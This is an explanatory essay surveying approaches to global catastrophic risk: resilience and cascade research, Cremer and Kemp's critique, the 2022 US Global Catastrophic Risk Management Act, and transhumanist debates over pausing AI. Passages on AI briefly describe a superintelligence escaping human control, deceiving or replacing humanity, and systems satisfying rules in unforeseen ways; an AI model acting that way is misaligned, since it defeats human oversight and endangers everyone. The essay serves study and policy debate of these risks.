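Some researchers would prepare for every kind of catastrophe with measures that help whatever the cause, as reusable respirators would in almost any severe pandemic. They look first for weak points in society, such as a food supply that depends on a few exporters, and only then consider the technologies or natural events that might strike those points.

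Much of this work comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Luke Kemp has studied how societies collapse. In 2013, Seth Baum, who co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and two colleagues described a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic interrupts a programme that has been cooling the Earth with particles in the upper atmosphere. Temperatures then rise quickly while society is already in trouble. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on feeding people when ordinary farming fails. The Global Challenges Foundation, which published the twelve-risk list in 2015, now argues that nobody can deal with such risks separately.

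### How a power cut becomes a food shortage

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) borrows three terms from disaster research. A hazard is an outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people likely to succumb to the hazard, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a town's position in an earthquake zone. The paper defines risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Nobody can put numbers into that formula for human extinction, but it is useful for showing that reducing any one of the three reduces the risk.

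A severe solar storm shows how hazard, vulnerability and exposure combine. The hazard is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, which can drive strong currents through long power lines and damage high-voltage transformers. Grids are vulnerable because replacement transformers take a long time to make. If enough transformers failed together, large regions might have no power for months. Factories would then stop making fertiliser and pesticides, and refineries would stop making diesel. Farms that rely most on these supplies are the most exposed.

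*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, a modelling study, estimates that if electricity grids failed worldwide, yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop, in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks. Losses would grow once the stocks ran out. An earlier thesis using the same type of model, Mörsdorf's *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (2021), put these later losses at 34 to 43 per cent. Industrialised regions would lose most, and Africa would lose less, probably because many of its farmers now use little fertiliser or machinery.

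Farmers feed roughly a third of the world's crop calories to animals, so people could in principle make up much of the first year's loss by eating that grain themselves. Moving it would be harder, because lorries would lack fuel and governments would probably ban exports to protect their own citizens. Hunger might then bring down the governments that had to organise the repairs.

A worldwide grid failure is the least likely part of this scenario, and people could interrupt the cascade at almost any point. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, lists several ways to do so. Utilities could shield equipment, shut it down automatically when astronomers give warning, keep spare transformers and build small local grids. Governments could store food.

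### Classifying disasters by what fails

Many other hazards could cause a similar food shortage. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts disasters by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. A system is critical if seriously disrupting it would greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Examples include the water cycle, the human body and the health service. Failures can spread through air and water, through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, or through networks such as air travel.

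People lack the technology to deflect a large asteroid, and dust from its impact would spread through the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin the food system. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could also block enough sunlight to ruin the food system. Food production that needs little sunlight would therefore help against all three, whereas deflecting asteroids would help against only one.

Looking at failures of prevention also separates cases that a list of hazards would group together. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected veterinary surveillance needs a different remedy from one that escapes from a laboratory. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that helps against several risks is not automatically better, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter. Their classification includes none of these factors, so it is more useful for choosing what to study than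 for deciding how to divide a budget.

### Boring apocalypses

Liu and colleagues doubt that catastrophe would need a spectacular cause. In what they call a boring apocalypse, several slow and fairly ordinary failures add up until a modest shock can bring society down. They divide vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from neglect, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes, or are side effects of other activities, as when farmers everywhere plant the same few crops. A few are deliberate, as when nuclear powers accept a greater risk of accidental war by keeping missiles ready to launch on warning, because they think this readiness strengthens deterrence.

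Liu and colleagues worry that a simple technical fix for one hazard may give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. The United Nations disaster-risk office has taken up similar ideas. *What could go wrong?* explains that, in its 2023 report, the office looked for hazards that could combine with vulnerabilities and exposures to set off a global cascade.

Historical evidence supports the warning about collapse better than it supports one about extinction. Weakened societies have often fallen to small shocks, but these collapses were regional and many people survived them. Nobody knows whether survivors could rebuild after a worldwide collapse, and Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of that question.

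Resilience is also useless against some hazards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that would make this part of space uninhabitable. Campaigners against superintelligence think it would be almost as hard to survive. If they are right, strong institutions would help mainly by preventing anyone from building it.

Less capable AI can still make other risks worse. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pathogen, but might also help a dictator find opponents. Such surveillance could also reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence. Willis and colleagues say that AI increases the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. They found little evidence on how likely an AI-enabled catastrophe is. But governments could reduce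 some of these dangers without first resolving the debate about superintelligence, for instance by keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), the best-known critique of the field's usual methods, came from inside the field. When they wrote it, Carla Zoe Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp was at the Cambridge centre. They republished it in an anthology of the centre's work (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

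Cremer and Kemp begin with the definition of existential risk. Bostrom and Ord define it partly by the loss of humanity's potential, and recognising that loss requires a view of what humanity ought to become. Cremer and Kemp find such a view in the field's most influential texts and call it the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, as would human extinction.

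Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined. He suggests humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know whether humanity's potential is safe until they have some idea what it is.

Second, they argue that few people share these values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Yet a small group of scholars, mostly at elite universities and with rich donors, advises governments on risks that everyone will bear.

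The values also influence the advice, because someone who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe has a reason not to stop a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for ranking AI as the greatest risk but recommending research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. They think many in the field wrongly assume that nobody can halt a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they cite military weather modification, which the United States used in Vietnam and which a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed.

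Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that the advice could itself cause a disaster. Governments often use threats to justify emergency powers and then keep those powers. The fear of sudden nuclear war helped to give American presidents sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed a hypothetical world in which some new technology would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. One of his proposed defences is to monitor everyone through wearable cameras and microphones, which he calls "freedom tags". Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would adopt the tags even if no such technology existed.

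Their evidence on emergency powers is mixed. The history of nuclear secrecy supports their argument fairly well. They also cite research that found more deaths in natural disasters where leaders used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. But leaders may use these powers when a response is already going badly, so the powers may not have caused the deaths.

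Cremer and Kemp propose four main changes:

- study how people might die out separately from the ethics of extinction and of what makes a good society
- state moral and factual assumptions openly
- adopt newer methods from climate science and disaster research
- bring in people with different values, and put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens

They expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes than a few experts, and voters to reject policies that might kill them.

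### How well the critique holds up

The argument about definitions is weakest against extinction itself. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so people can work to prevent it without agreeing on humanity's potential, as Cremer and Kemp accept. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculation also doesn't depend on transhumanism. The argument is stronger against the wider category of existential risk, which includes futures that some people would be happy to live in.

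The complaint that the field rarely considers stopping a technology was fairer in 2021 than it is now. Signatories of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence want the ban lifted only if the public supports it, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted. But MIRI's draft treaty, which would monitor chips and researchers, shows that a ban can also be dangerous in the way Cremer and Kemp describe.

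Their confidence in democracy is harder to share. The United States was a democracy when it gave its presidents sole control over nuclear launches, and future people have no vote. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have made detailed recommendations, but they heard from experts who agreed about the basic science, whereas experts on superintelligence disagree about most of the basic questions. An assembly on superintelligence could still judge how much surveillance its members would accept in exchange for a lower risk, a question on which experts have no special authority.

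### Food, institutions and climate

Anyone who accepts the case for studying fragility would spend more on measures that help in many disasters, such as stored food, spare equipment and competent public institutions. ALLFED concentrates on food. *ALLFED's 2024 Highlights* describes research on farming seaweed and on moving crops to places where they could still grow after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption. It recommends national plans and investment, along with trials and research on how quickly production could expand. The trials matter because a food that can be produced on a small farm may be of little use if it takes years to produce in quantity.

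Climate change also ranks higher on this view. Founders Pledge and 80,000 Hours rank it lower partly because it is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Cremer and Kemp reject that test and ask how much warming raises the overall chance of catastrophe, including by weakening societies that then face another shock. This question is better but much harder to answer. Almost every social problem makes a society more fragile, so without an estimate of each effect's size, the approach could justify spending on nearly anything.

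In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025) cover climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. The AI chapter is about military use, whereas the campaigners mainly worry about a system that escapes human control. Rockström, Denton and colleagues agree that the world needs better global governance.

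### The American law of 2022

The United States has put part of this thinking into law. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2022) argued that federal agencies treated global threats separately, with different priorities and urgency, and that nobody had ever assessed them together. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to change this, and it became law that December. The Act, now in the U.S. Code, defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out the part of Bostrom's definition that Cremer and Kemp dispute.

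The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic risk within a year and then every ten years. The assessment must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years. The department must also write a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise.

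The U.S. Code requires the planners to assume a cascade in which several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments have also failed or are largely out of action, and the armed forces can do little to help. These assumptions are unusually grim for a civil emergency plan, but the Act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work.

Willis and colleagues wrote the first assessment for the department. They thank Jason Matheny of RAND, who wrote the 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, for his advice. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, says the assessment was published around 30 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It concludes that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI appear to be growing, though the trend for AI is very uncertain, and that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes are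 steady or falling. Willis and colleagues think four factors will govern how the risks change: interactions among the hazards, technological change, global governance and failures of human development.

Besides deaths, they consider damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health. A disaster that killed relatively few people could still count as a catastrophe if it stopped a society from functioning.

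They also decided not to make probabilities central, although Congress had asked for estimates of likelihood. Geologists calculate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years. For nuclear war this century, published estimates range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. Comparing these figures directly would make the nuclear estimates look far better founded than they are. The decision is reasonable, but it gives officials less help in choosing between a volcano observatory and arms control.

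The assessment gives a less alarming picture of climate change than Cremer and Kemp do. It rates 2 degrees of warming as likely, and as catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, and puts the chance of more than 4 degrees below 1 per cent. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that give a 10 per cent chance of more than 6 degrees. Different periods and assumptions about emissions may explain part of that gap, but it is large enough to affect where climate change ranks among the risks.

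The Act is still in force. *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex*, PolicyRisk's copy of the section on the strategy, was updated in April 2026 and still includes the requirement. FEMA does not appear to have published the strategy or any exercise results, and the next assessment is not due until December 2033.

FEMA's future is uncertain. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). By September 2026, Congress and the administration were considering reforms that might give the states a larger role, according to the Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026). States may be able to manage more floods and storms themselves, but the 2022 Act is meant for disasters in which state governments have largely stopped working.

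## The transhumanist view: risk as one item in a programme of human enhancement

The American law of 2022 is about keeping people alive through a disaster. Transhumanists want that too, as a first step. They also hope people will live far longer, think more clearly and remake their bodies as they choose. They fear extinction partly because it would end that project when it had barely begun.

### Longer lives, better minds and a choice of body

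In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanists as people who seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human form. He treats humanity as the form intelligent life happens to have now, and some of the later dispute over AI depends on this distinction between intelligent life and humanity.

Ageing is the usual first target. *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (Vita-More 1983, last revised 2020) calls it a disease and considers enhancing the body and brain essential. Some transhumanists pay companies to freeze their bodies at death, in case doctors can later revive them. Proposals for the mind range from memory drugs to uploading, which would copy the structure of a brain into a computer and run it as software. Transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be the same person.

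Bostrom argues in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the movement doesn't depend on such inventions. Embryo screening, prosthetics and drugs for concentration already exist, and transhumanists want everyone to have safe access to them. They also insist on "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone.

### Risk in the Transhumanist Declaration

In *Transhumanist Declaration*, an April 1998 email to fellow transhumanists, Bostrom (1998) announced a statement of their shared principles in a version "that will have to do for now". The board of Humanity+ adopted the present text, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), in March 2009. According to that text, the original had 22 authors, including More, Vita-More and Sandberg. The two versions treat risk quite differently.

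| Subject | Early text (1998 to 2002) | 2009 text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study the coming technologies and their long-term consequences | Study them, and work out how to reduce risks and speed up benefits |
| Bans | Openness to technology works better than prohibition | No clause |
| Extinction | A tragedy, as is losing the benefits through fear and needless bans | Reducing existential risks is an urgent priority and needs heavy funding |
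| Source of danger | A disaster or war involving advanced technologies | Mainly misuse of new technologies, in ways both "drastic" and "subtle" |
| Future generations | No clause | People have moral responsibilities towards them |

The early Transhumanist Declaration mentioned extinction to balance a warning about bans. By 2009 that warning was gone, and the list of priorities included Bostrom's term "existential risk". The *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), a French translation, states that transhumanism supports no politician, party or programme. The 2009 text omits this statement and has a clause on how governments should make policy.

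The Transhumanist Declaration lists reducing existential risk in the same clause as preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom, and it does not rank these aims. A follower of maxipok would put reducing existential risk far above the others, while someone who joined the movement to avoid dying of old age might well start with preserving life and health. Bostrom thinks a permanent block on changing human biology might also be an existential catastrophe, so a transhumanist can cite the clause to oppose a ban on such changes as well as to support protection against a pathogen.

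### More's proactionary principle

More's rule for deciding about new technologies began as an attack on the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties include. Under a well-known version of that principle, the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, people should guard against a threatened harm even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. More thought this counted the harm a technology might do and ignored the harm of going without it. He developed an alternative after an Extropy Institute summit in 2004, and the institute published it as *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). That November More (2005) sent a ten-part version to the extropians' list for comment. Its main rules are:

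- whoever proposes a restriction must justify it
- the benefits lost through a restriction count as fully as the harms it prevents
- natural and man-made risks face the same standard
- known and immediate threats come before hypothetical and distant ones
- a restriction needs a harm that is both severe and reasonably probable, and must be in proportion to it
- decision-makers set a date to look at the question again

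Chlorinated drinking water, one of More's examples, shows how the rules work. In 1974 chemists reported that chlorine reacts with decaying plant matter in water to form chloroform and similar compounds, some of which cause cancer in laboratory animals at high doses. Under a strict reading of the Wingspread rule, waterworks might have had to prove these compounds safe before using chlorine at all. Under More's rules, officials first consider what would happen without chlorine. Typhoid and cholera would return, and their harm would be certain and immediate, whereas the cancer risk is small, uncertain and decades away. Chlorination therefore continues, but the by-products still deserve a proportionate remedy, such as filtering out more of the plant matter before adding chlorine. Officials also limit the by-products and review that limit as evidence comes in. American regulators did roughly this,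 setting a limit in 1979 and later tightening it.

The principle works well for chlorine because a mistake would show up slowly, and a town could change its treatment. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe the underlying choice as between fixing problems along the way and resolving them before anyone acts. More prefers the former because people learn by acting, but they can learn from a mistake only if enough of them survive it.

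More's rules conflict when applied to superintelligence. Extinction is hypothetical, which lowers its priority, but irreversible, which raises it. More also tells decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, so someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction could follow his principle and support a halt. The burden of proof is decisive only when people cannot agree on the probability, in which case More would let development continue and the campaigners would stop it.

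### Why enthusiasts worried first

People have reason to fear a superintelligence only if they think machines could one day outdo them. In the 1980s and 1990s, transhumanists discussed the idea constantly, while most scientists and officials gave it little thought. Transhumanists who expected to live for centuries also had a personal stake in what happened in the 2050s. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular nanotechnology, co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for the technology and make its development safe. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) described possible futures ranging from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life.

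In a CNN interview before the 2008 Oxford conference, Bostrom said that a mistake with superintelligence could end in human extinction. He also said he wanted to preserve the best of being human and "maybe even amplify that". The IEET, the technoprogressive institute he chaired, was delighted with the coverage (*Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN*, 2008).

People can notice a danger early and still misjudge it. Those inclined to expect rapid progress will tend to overestimate both the benefits and the dangers of a technology. The transhumanists' record is mixed. The nanotech assembler still does not exist, but machine intelligence has advanced far faster than most of their critics expected.

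Some of those who came to fear advanced technology had been enthusiastic about it several years earlier. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, invited people to join a new mailing list for "singularitarians", who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than human, "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky thought the extropians talked too much and did too little, so he restricted membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money". He noted that brains were in oversupply and was ready to relax the standards for "any random millionaire". He excluded several subjects from discussion, including philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle.

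The excluded questions later changed his mind. By his own later account, he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In the early 2000s he gave this up. He now thought that intelligence was the power to reach goals, and that a machine could have almost any goal. He began to look for a way to build what he called Friendly AI. He thought a list of rules would fail, because a powerful system would satisfy the rules in unforeseen ways. He wanted to design the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully.

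Companies then built AI by training systems whose workings nobody could understand, and Yudkowsky came to think that aligning a superintelligence built this way was nearly impossible. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but would not be enough.

Throughout, Yudkowsky never doubted that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. He only changed his view of what it would do with that power, which is why he could go from trying to hasten it to trying to ban it while keeping most of his other beliefs. Rudolf and Florence, in *Positive visions for AI*, trace the whole AI safety movement to people on his later mailing list, SL4, who were aiming for an intelligence explosion and the settlement of the universe. That account fits the founders but is too simple for the field in 2026.

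### How the movement divided

The first public quarrel came in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of the dangers. His opponents replied that a ban was unrealistic, would deprive people of great benefits, and might increase the risk by driving the work underground or to less careful countries. Transhumanists who oppose a pause still use all three arguments.

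Yudkowsky and Bostrom made risk their main work. More, Vita-More and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel stayed closer to the original transhumanist programme and came to see halting advanced AI as a serious danger. They point out that people are already dying of ageing, which advanced AI might prevent. Goertzel adds that AI could produce vaccines against biological weapons or defences against asteroids, so humanity might also die out without it. More fears that only an authoritarian world government could enforce a halt. The surveillance that MIRI's draft treaty would need gives this fear some basis, but a treaty under which governments count chips would still be much less than a world government.

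Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a younger and more combative movement that spread on Twitter from 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted there as Beff Jezos. Its supporters argue that life and markets both tend to capture more energy and produce more intelligence, and that people should help this process along and resist central control of it. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed existential risk among the ideas he opposed, and wrote that if people die because AI that could have saved them was delayed, their deaths are a form of murder.

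The e/acc argument from physics is weak because a natural tendency need not be good for anyone. Cancer cells also capture energy and multiply. The objection to concentrated power is more serious, and many people who fear extinction share it. Accelerationists adopted the extropians' trust in markets and spontaneous order, but More's principle is much more cautious than their position because it allows restrictions where the danger is severe and reasonably probable.

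### What transhumanists said about a pause, 2023 to 2026

Max More immediately opposed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. "The 6-month moratorium is a terrible idea," he wrote, as Cannon (2023) reports in *AI Apocalypse*. He argued that China and Russia would not comply, and that companies would have more computing power waiting when the pause ended, so progress might then come in a dangerous leap. He also thought a pause would hold back medicine, and pointed out that people have wrongly predicted global disaster for centuries. The risk of a leap is a good objection to a short pause, but a weaker one to a treaty that also limits chips. The failed predictions prove little, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction.

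Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, opposes the moratorium, as More does, even though he agrees with Yudkowsky about the size of the risk. He doubts that a moratorium would stop secret projects, and would rather spread power more widely.

More then wrote an essay on "existential opportunity", and David Wood, who runs the discussion group London Futurists, replied to it. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the system is agentic, deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold and each has an independent 50 per cent chance, the risk is only 0.4 per cent. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, through hacking, design flaws or clashes between systems, so their probabilities should be added.

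Each method suits a different question. Multiplying is correct for the steps of a single route, but the conditions are not independent, because a deceptive system that can improve itself is also harder to control. Multiplying the same eight conditions at 90 per cent each gives 43 per cent. In reply, More said he had been uneasy about multiplying and had come to treat the conditions as obstacles to one particular scenario. He accepted Wood's approach for the full range of AI risks.

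They disagreed more firmly about regulation. Wood would let people learn from local failures but wants much stricter rules where failure could ruin everyone. More opposes a central department for AI because he expects it to block useful work and fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, and he cites the American nuclear regulator as an example. He would instead hold the makers and users of AI liable for harm and have them insure against it. Liability is a sensible tool for most harms but not for extinction, because no court would be left to award damages, and a company facing a loss far larger than its assets has too little reason to avoid it.

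In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023), who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), applied More's principle to the letter. He would accept a ban on a chatbot that demonstrably turned its users into murderers, but not on a technology merely because it "might eventually serve as the seed of something dangerous". He thought language models could never become AGI, and was almost certain that even GPT-6 would be unable to make large creative leaps beyond its training data. That forecast has failed, because AI models have since proved mathematical results that had defeated people for decades. Under the proactionary principle, a change this large is a reason to revisit the decision, though not necessarily to reverse it.

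In January 2026 Humanity+ brought More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky together online, some 25 years after they argued about the same questions on the extropians' list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a wide gap between Yudkowsky and the other speakers. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and stressed the danger of not building AI. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, Yudkowsky said they disagreed about predictions, not values. He also had "some hope" for making people more intelligent, because a person starts out friendly and others can check whether they remain so after the change. Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of superintelligence, has therefore kept a good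 part of the transhumanist programme.

Zoltan Istvan founded a political party on transhumanist ideas and spent years campaigning for longer lives. BeInCrypto reports that he then set that cause aside to warn about AI in his campaign for governor of California in the 2026 election. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that as governor he would look for every way "to stop the creation of superintelligence to save humanity". He still favours AI that falls short of superintelligence, so his position is now close to ControlAI's.

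### Successors or extinction

A disagreement about who has to survive underlies the argument about pauses. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk concerns the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or of its potential. If people gradually changed themselves until nobody was biologically human, the human species would literally be extinct, but this could happen without anyone dying. It would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and many transhumanists would call it a success.

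Some would go further and count machines as humanity's heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec called them "mind children" in a late-1980s book. Giulio Prisco, who wrote Mindplex's account of the January debate, uses the same phrase. He believes the future belongs to AI and wants people to treat such systems as part of humanity. On this view, the end of biological humans might resemble one generation succeeding another, provided what came after them was worth having.

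Bostrom's sum of future lives can support this view. Its highest total, 10⁵², includes minds that run on computers, and the total would be almost the same whether or not those minds descended from human beings. Someone who opposes extinction because it would harm people now alive can more easily reject the view, since a flourishing machine civilisation would not compensate the people it had replaced.

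Most campaigners put human beings first. The 2023 letter asked whether anyone should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it made no exception for replacements with impressive abilities. The Future of Life Institute presents its Pro-Human AI Declaration as a choice between replacing humans in ever more roles and using AI to amplify human potential. That wording is mainly about work and power, but it gives priority to human beings, unlike More's 1990 definition of transhumanism. Unions and churches would be unlikely to endorse a declaration that left open whether humans should be replaced.

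Few transhumanists would accept the violent replacement of humanity. In his history of the movement, Bostrom agrees with its conservative opponents that it would be an atrocity for posthumans to murder or enslave humans. He also writes that building a machine able to destroy the human race, without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards, could count as a crime against humanity. An essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats upheaval as a threat and neglects the prospects it might open. The essay considers the death of a large part of humanity more likely than extinction. But those who died would not benefit from these prospects, and More's own principle gives first priority to risks to human and other intelligent life.

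Yudkowsky's objection to machine heirs is mostly a prediction that a superintelligence made by present methods would fill the world with something worthless, such as the paperclips in the well-known example. Sandberg was more hopeful in January, according to Stellar Moments. He suggested that an AI might outgrow a crude goal, much as humans came to care about many things even though natural selection favours only the spread of genes. The comparison is also discouraging, because several other human species once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens* and none of them is left.

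Whether machine successors would be worth having also depends on whether they would feel anything, and nobody has a test for that. Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will come to treat AI as conscious regardless of scientific proof. Prisco finds this prediction encouraging, but it gives anyone who would accept only conscious successors a reason for delay, because people might hand over the world to machines before they knew whether those machines were conscious.

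## The technoprogressive view: democratic regulation and fair access

James Hughes, the best-known technoprogressive, is a sociologist who founded the IEET with Bostrom and is its executive director. He wants many of the same technologies as Max More but trusts governments much more to manage them. According to the IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, a new technology benefits people only if democratic governments regulate it openly for safety and effectiveness and everyone can then get it on fair terms. A drug that slowed ageing, for example, would have to pass clinical trials, and public health systems would have to offer it to people who couldn't afford it.

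Technoprogressives argue to other futurists that markets alone will not make technology safe or distribute it fairly. They also tell the political left that technologies it distrusts could free people from disease and drudgery. They regard extinction as one of several harms that good government should prevent, and have never given it the priority it has under maxipok.

### One programme in five

The IEET started with five programmes. Hughes listed them in *A New Focus for the IEET*, a statement that the IEET (2016) published when it changed course:

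- the "longevity dividend", meaning what a society would gain if its people stayed healthy for longer
- the rights of persons, including some animals and perhaps one day machines, along with reproductive and disability rights
- criticism of films, television and fiction that treat new technology mainly as a menace
- catastrophic risk, including the ways technology could reduce it
- "Cyborg Buddha", on how brain technologies might affect moral behaviour and spiritual life

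Bostrom chaired the IEET while it ran this programme, but an organisation that fully accepted his argument about future lives would have spent nearly everything on the fourth item. The IEET treated catastrophe as another case of its general claim that a technology may kill or save people depending on who controls it. Its writers could call for both publicly funded ageing research and a treaty on dangerous technologies without deciding which mattered more.

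In a typical IEET piece on catastrophic risk, Wilson and Baum (2013) pointed out that people can develop bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering anywhere in the world, and argued for an international treaty covering all four. But the IEET never had much money for such work. By Hughes's account, its agenda suited an organisation with a budget of several million dollars, but it ran on a few tens of thousands a year.

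### The case for global regulators

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) replied to Bill Joy's call to give up the most dangerous new technologies. He agreed that the dangers were real and thought even a slight chance of such a large catastrophe deserved attention. But like Joy's other opponents, he considered a ban unrealistic, because governments wanted the benefits and would need to study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines against them.

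Hughes proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and punish violations with measures ranging from economic sanctions to military force. His closest model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe use of nuclear power and checks that governments are not secretly making bombs.

This plan faces much the same obstacle as a ban. Hughes himself describes how the United States and the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors into their weapons facilities at any time. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan for inspections under the biological weapons treaty, partly to protect the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Unlike a ban, regulation lets governments that accept inspectors keep the useful technology. That gives them a reason to join, but it has not yet been enough to persuade the most powerful ones.

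Hughes thought AI would be the hardest technology to monitor. He wrote that researchers would not need an identifiable facility, so monitors would have to search the world's computer networks for dangerous systems. So far he has been wrong, because inspectors could find the data centres that train leading models, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes. He was more perceptive about alignment. He expected that attempts to build moral rules into a machine that could learn and change would work about as well as moral education works on people.

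He also expected private companies to neglect safety research because preventing a hypothetical catastrophe isn't profitable, and he suggested taxing the companies whose technologies created the danger. He worried more about secret military programmes and groups hiding in closed countries than about published science. His plan included free societies, where he thought trade unions and campaigners could legally organise and raise the alarm.

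In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk to the Mountain View seminar in November 2008, Hughes (2008) named the bodies he had in mind. Most already existed but lacked money or power.

| Threat | Body | What Hughes wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | IAEA | Troops to support its inspectors |
| Engineered pathogens | A new international convention | Licences for people who use DNA-printing machines, and tracking of each machine |
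| Pandemics | World Health Organization | Power to make countries report outbreaks within 24 hours |
| Asteroids | UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | Responsibility for detecting and dealing with them |
| Powerful computers | Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports | Controls to keep them from countries such as North Korea |
| War and genocide | United Nations | A standing army in place of borrowed peacekeepers |

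He mentioned a Tobin tax, a small charge on international currency trades, as a way to pay for some of this. He also wanted the United States to pay the roughly $2 billion it owed the United Nations, a sum he put at about 0.2 per cent of what the country had just spent on the financial crisis.

Hughes thought his audience had a "strong libertarian bias". Anders Sandberg had warned that morning about the risks of government, and Hughes replied that too little government was also a risk. His main example was that Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than living without a government affected the average Somali, which is a poor comparison because Stalin's famines and terror killed millions. The weakness of existing agreements was better evidence. China had tried to cover up the SARS outbreak, and governments had promised under the Hyogo Framework to prepare for disasters,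 but nobody could make them do it.

Hughes himself raised the most serious objection, which is that a representative world body would give a large share of its power to authoritarian governments, since between a quarter and a half of humanity then lived under them. He expected those governments to become more democratic in time. Anyone who doubts that has good reason to hesitate before giving such a body an army, even if the danger it is meant to prevent is real.

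### How millennial thinking distorts judgement

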